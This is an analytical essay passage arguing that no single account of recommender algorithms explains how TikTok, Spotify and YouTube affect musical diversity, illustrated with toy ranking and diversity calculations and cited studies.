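### Four single accounts

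Internet activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book about personalised news and search results. In music, the idea is that a recommender learns what someone likes, keeps offering it, and so narrows what that person hears. Anderson and colleagues cited Pariser's book in their Spotify study, and their finding that programmed listening was less diverse than organic listening is consistent with that idea.

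Other evidence is less favourable. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research mostly about news, found more support for the idea that people's exposure narrows than for the idea that they are completely enclosed. Coavoux and Aussant matched French users of streaming platforms with similar non-users in a 2018 survey and found that the users had more varied tastes in music, films and television. They suspect that platforms broaden tastes mainly by changing what the market offers.

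The long-tail account is more optimistic. Chris Anderson, then editor of Wired magazine, argued in the 2000s that online shops with unlimited shelf space and good recommendations would move sales from hits to a "long tail" of niche products. Spotify makes a similar claim for streaming in general. Its top 50 artists received 13 per cent of its American streams in 2023, while the top 50 took nearly 25 per cent of American sales at the height of the CD era. But sales and streams count listening differently, and Spotify's comparison does not separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of a bigger catalogue.

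Many musicians believe that recommenders benefit superstars. One submission to the British parliamentary inquiry complained that platforms favour artists "at the top of the pyramid" and the record companies behind them. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues cite simulations by Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) in which recommenders made sales less diverse, partly because they could not recommend products with little sales history. But British streaming data showed a slight shift away from the most popular tracks after 2018.

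The filter-bubble and long-tail accounts can both be true if each listener hears a single niche but different listeners hear many different niches. The long-tail and superstar accounts contradict each other, but both can be wrong. At Netflix, for example, better recommendations mainly helped moderately popular titles.

The popular form of a fourth account is that all ranking by engagement exploits what people do on impulse at the expense of what they would choose on reflection. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) make a more precise and limited claim. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest would rather the host took the bowl away.

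In their model, a person consumes items one at a time. Each item is worth v on average until the person has had enough, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a chance q that the person still wants more. There is also a chance p that they take the next item on impulse, whether or not they want it. On average,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

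In both formulas, the first term covers the items the person wants and the second covers the extra ones they consume on impulse. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. A person with a q of 0.9 and a p of 0 consumes ten items, wants all of them and gains 10. A person with a q of 5/6 and a p of 0.8 also consumes ten items, but wants only six and gains 2. A company that measures only session length can't tell these two people apart. If it keeps making its content harder to resist without making it better, sessions lengthen until the person's benefit reaches zero, and then they quit altogether.

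But a longer session can also mean that people like the content more, in which case ranking for engagement may benefit them. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore say that engagement ranking isn't always harmful and that its effect depends on the content.

Their model also concerns how happy people are with what they consume, not how varied it is. A listener who wants ten fado songs and hears them gets the full benefit, even though the effective number of styles is 1. Even if impulse explained much of the time people spend on all three platforms, we would not know whether their music had become more or less diverse.

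### The case against a single account

The argument against all such accounts runs as follows:

1. TikTok, Spotify and YouTube rank different units for different targets.
2. Those differences change which music people hear.
3. On the same measure of diversity, the effects go in different directions on different platforms.
4. Therefore, no single statement about what "the algorithm" does to musical diversity is true of all three.

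The conclusion depends only on the claim about direction. If TikTok's recommender made listening more concentrated and Spotify's made it less concentrated, no single statement about concentration would fit both, whatever the cause. The claims about units and targets are meant to explain the difference, but they could be true without supporting the conclusion, since three different targets might all favour the same hits.

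### Do the platforms have different targets?

One objection is that all three companies want to retain their users. TikTok's leaked document names retention and time spent in the app, Spotify earns more when subscribers stay, and YouTube judges satisfaction partly by whether people return.

However, platforms with the same goal can still rank songs differently. Suppose Spotify adopted TikTok's leaked formula but still ranked whole tracks. The table leaves out comments and uses the invented weights from the earlier dance and recipe example: 3 for a like, 0.02 for each second of playtime and 0.5 for a play. The listener in Lisbon knows the fado song well and would play most of it, but is more likely to press "like" on the new song from Recife.

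| Points | Fado, 15-second clip | Recife song, 15-second clip | Fado, whole track | Recife song, whole track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like (2% or 10%) | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Playtime | 0.28 (14 s) | 0.24 (12 s) | 3.40 (170 s) | 2.20 (110 s) |
| Play (90% or 70%) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Score | 0.79 | 0.89 | 3.91 | 2.85 |

The Recife song ranks first as a clip but not as a whole track, even though the formula, the listener and the songs are the same. A whole track lasts long enough for playtime to outweigh everything else in the formula.

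Spotify's engineers could correct for this by cutting the weight on playtime to a tenth, which would put the Recife song back in the lead, 0.87 to 0.85. But no change of weights would let Spotify's listeners spread the song by making videos with it. The difference in ranking units therefore supports the argument better than the difference in targets does, and the units are also better documented than the formulas.

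A related objection is that the formats are converging. YouTube has added Shorts, and TikTok has allowed videos of up to ten minutes since 2022. *EmoTrack* (2026), which tested an app for reflecting on one's YouTube habits, found that short videos made up 46 per cent of the videos 13 regular viewers watched in a week. The sample is tiny, and the percentage counts a 20-second clip and an hour-long mix equally. The study also cites 2024 research showing that most channels made fewer regular videos once they were posting Shorts steadily. By the end of 2022, Shorts were getting five times as many views per video as regular uploads.

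If the ranking unit matters as much as the Spotify example suggests, Shorts should treat songs much as TikTok does, and differently from the rest of YouTube. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) gives some support for dividing platforms by format, as it found that Kuaishou, a large Chinese short-video app, differs from sites for longer videos. But nobody seems to have tested the prediction for music, and Mosnar and colleagues noted in 2025 that there were no audits of Shorts.

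The single accounts therefore still fail, despite the platforms' convergence. But that convergence is a reason against using one account per company, because YouTube would need at least two, and one of them might also cover TikTok.

### Do the targets explain the differences in music?

The platforms also differ in their listeners, interfaces, licences and catalogues, and any of these could explain why people hear different music on them. In *Towards a New Interface for Music Listening* (2023), users describing YouTube's advantages for music mentioned unofficial recordings 14 times, recommendations 10 times and the variety of playlists 9 times. Some also chose YouTube because it was free. Spotify could not have recommended "Plastic Love" before the song was officially available there, whatever ranking formula it used.

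A platform's audience can also affect musical diversity. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which the most popular music satisfied younger people more easily than older ones, so an app with younger users might have more concentrated listening than one with older users, even if both ran the same software. *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations* cites research in which people with varied tastes also seem to rely less on recommendations. A researcher who compares heavy and light users of a recommender may therefore mistake a difference between people for an effect of the software.

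Suppose two services use the same formula, which plays each listener only the style they have played most. Each service has four listeners, and each listener gives 70 per cent of their plays to a favourite style and 10 per cent to each of three others. On service A, each listener has a different favourite (samba, fado, techno or metal), while on service B everyone's favourite is samba.

| Effective number of styles | A before | A after | B before | B after |
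|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Aggregate diversity | 4 | 4 | 2.6 | 1 |

The formula narrows each listener's range of music by the same amount on both services, but aggregate diversity stays the same on one and collapses on the other. A difference between two platforms' music therefore doesn't show that their targets differ. The example is equally a problem for a single account of all three platforms, because the same formula can affect aggregate diversity differently on different services.

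In *Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content*, a report for the European Commission, Clarke, Vroonhof and colleagues (2026) found that real recommenders can also pick up local music when people already listen to it. According to Side-Line's *Is Europe’s music being erased on streaming platforms like Spotify?*, the researchers fed lists of songs into a streaming service's official recommendation tool. When a list contained no local artists, the share of local songs in the recommendations was close to zero in every country. Adding local songs raised the share, though by less in some small countries that have the same language as a bigger market.

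The best reply to the objection comes from experiments within one service, which show that ranking affects which music people hear even when the audience, catalogue and licences stay the same. YouTube Music's correction for screen position raised engagement with novel music and lowered engagement with new releases. In Hansen's simulation with Spotify data, rewarding variety led to recommendations of less popular music.

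It is much less clear how far ranking explains the differences between platforms. Most effects in the YouTube Music tests were below 5 per cent, whereas Spotify's Top 100 featured five times as many songs as TikTok's over two years. But the tests adjusted an existing system, and replacing its whole target might have a much larger effect.

### Do the effects go in different directions?

No published study appears to have applied one measure of musical diversity to TikTok, Spotify and YouTube together, and the closest attempts are all incomplete.

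*Examining Platformization in Cultural Production* (Ta, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports the label shares from the chart comparison that UC Davis summarised. The three major labels had 50 per cent of the places on TikTok's daily chart and 76 per cent on Spotify's. If we treat major and independent labels as two categories, the effective number of categories is 2.0 for TikTok and 1.7 for Spotify. TikTok's chart was therefore more diverse by type of label, although it featured far fewer songs.

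In a master's thesis, *All Musicians are Equal, but Some Musicians are More Equal than Others*, Moccia (2019) calculated Gini coefficients for the most popular songs on YouTube, Spotify and Apple Music. Popularity was fairly even within each Top 100 but much more concentrated within each Top 2,500. YouTube's chart differed most from the others in language, genre and artists' home countries.

MIDiA Research's *What happens when every platform has different top artists?* covers all three platforms. It discusses the data company Chartmetric's lists of ten "breakthrough artists" for each of eight platforms in the first half of 2022. The lists were completely different. But services with different top tens can be equally diverse, and short lists of fast-rising artists would probably differ a lot anyway.

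| Study | Platforms | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Ta and colleagues | TikTok, Spotify | Number of songs, time on the chart, labels, genres, themes |
| Moccia | YouTube, Spotify, Apple Music | Concentration, language, genre, country |
| MIDiA Research | TikTok, YouTube, Spotify and five others | Names of breakthrough artists |

All three studies compare the music on the platforms, not the effects of the recommenders. TikTok's chart might be just as concentrated if its feed showed videos at random, because people copy one another. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confidently identify the cause because the two platforms differ in too many ways.

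The claim that the three platforms push diversity in different directions is unproven. To test it, a study would need to record every song that random samples of users heard on each platform in the same country and weeks, including songs in TikTok videos and YouTube mixes. It would also need a comparison group on each platform without personalised ranking.

However, evidence from outside these three platforms is enough to show that recommendation neither always narrows nor always broadens what people consume, because one clear exception refutes a claim about all recommenders. Villermet and colleagues found that Deezer's algorithm leaned towards lesser-known artists while its editors leaned towards stars. In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, one recommender greatly concentrated shopping but hardly changed the concentration of music listening.

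More cautious general accounts are still possible. Perhaps most recommenders concentrate listening most of the time, and refuting that would take the missing study. There might also be a shared mechanism. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations and Netflix's experiment both suggest that recommenders work best for items with plenty of data, and that could well be true on TikTok, Spotify and YouTube. But we can't predict from this whether diversity will rise or fall, since the gains may go to moderately popular songs or to hits.

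### Should we explain the whole system instead?

A different objection is that separate accounts overlook how the platforms affect one another. A song may start in a TikTok video, gain listeners on Spotify and then do well on YouTube. Clarke and colleagues describe discovery as an ecosystem with six connected parts, including users' backgrounds, app design and the systems that use people's behaviour to make later suggestions.

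Suppose a song would find 1,000 listeners on TikTok and 1,000 on Spotify if the two were unconnected (all the numbers are invented). Some listeners then carry it across:

TikTok listeners = 1,000 + 0.1 × Spotify listeners

Spotify listeners = 1,000 + 0.2 × TikTok listeners

The song ends up with about 1,122 listeners on TikTok and 1,224 on Spotify. If TikTok changes its ranking and brings the song only 500 listeners by itself, the totals fall to 612 on TikTok and 1,122 on Spotify. The song's Spotify audience shrinks by 8 per cent even though Spotify changed nothing, and a researcher who looked only at Spotify might blame its recommender.

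There is some evidence of such links. In the MIDiA Research article, Chartmetric credits TikTok with driving many of the breakthroughs on YouTube and Spotify. Winkler and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which removing clips from a TikTok-style platform reduced viewing of the full television shows by about 3 per cent.

Ta and colleagues found signs of the opposite order. Of the 68 songs that reached both Top 100 charts, 50 entered Spotify's first and only 8 entered TikTok's first. But tracks from a star's new album can enter Spotify's chart almost at once, while TikTok users need time to make enough videos for a song to chart there. A song could also spread through a few thousand TikTok videos, enter Spotify's chart as a result, and reach TikTok's Top 100 only later. So the order in which a song enters the charts doesn't show which platform influenced the other.

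For most songs, the links look weak. Feed.fm's *Inside the social charts* (2026), a blog post by a company that supplies music to apps, reports that 13 of the 16 songs that topped the Hot 100 in 2024 were linked to a TikTok trend. But only 24 of the more than 600 songs that went viral on TikTok that year reached the Hot 100.

The objection is right that nobody can neatly divide a song's total audience between the platforms. It also means that an account of Spotify alone will miss some of the reasons people hear what they do there. But it doesn't justify a single account of "the algorithm", because each number in the two equations depends on something different. The 500 or 1,000 listeners the song finds on TikTok by itself depend on how TikTok ranks videos and how many people reuse the sound. The 0.2 depends on how easily a viewer can get from a video to the full song, and a button that saves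 songs to Spotify could raise it without any change to either company's ranking.
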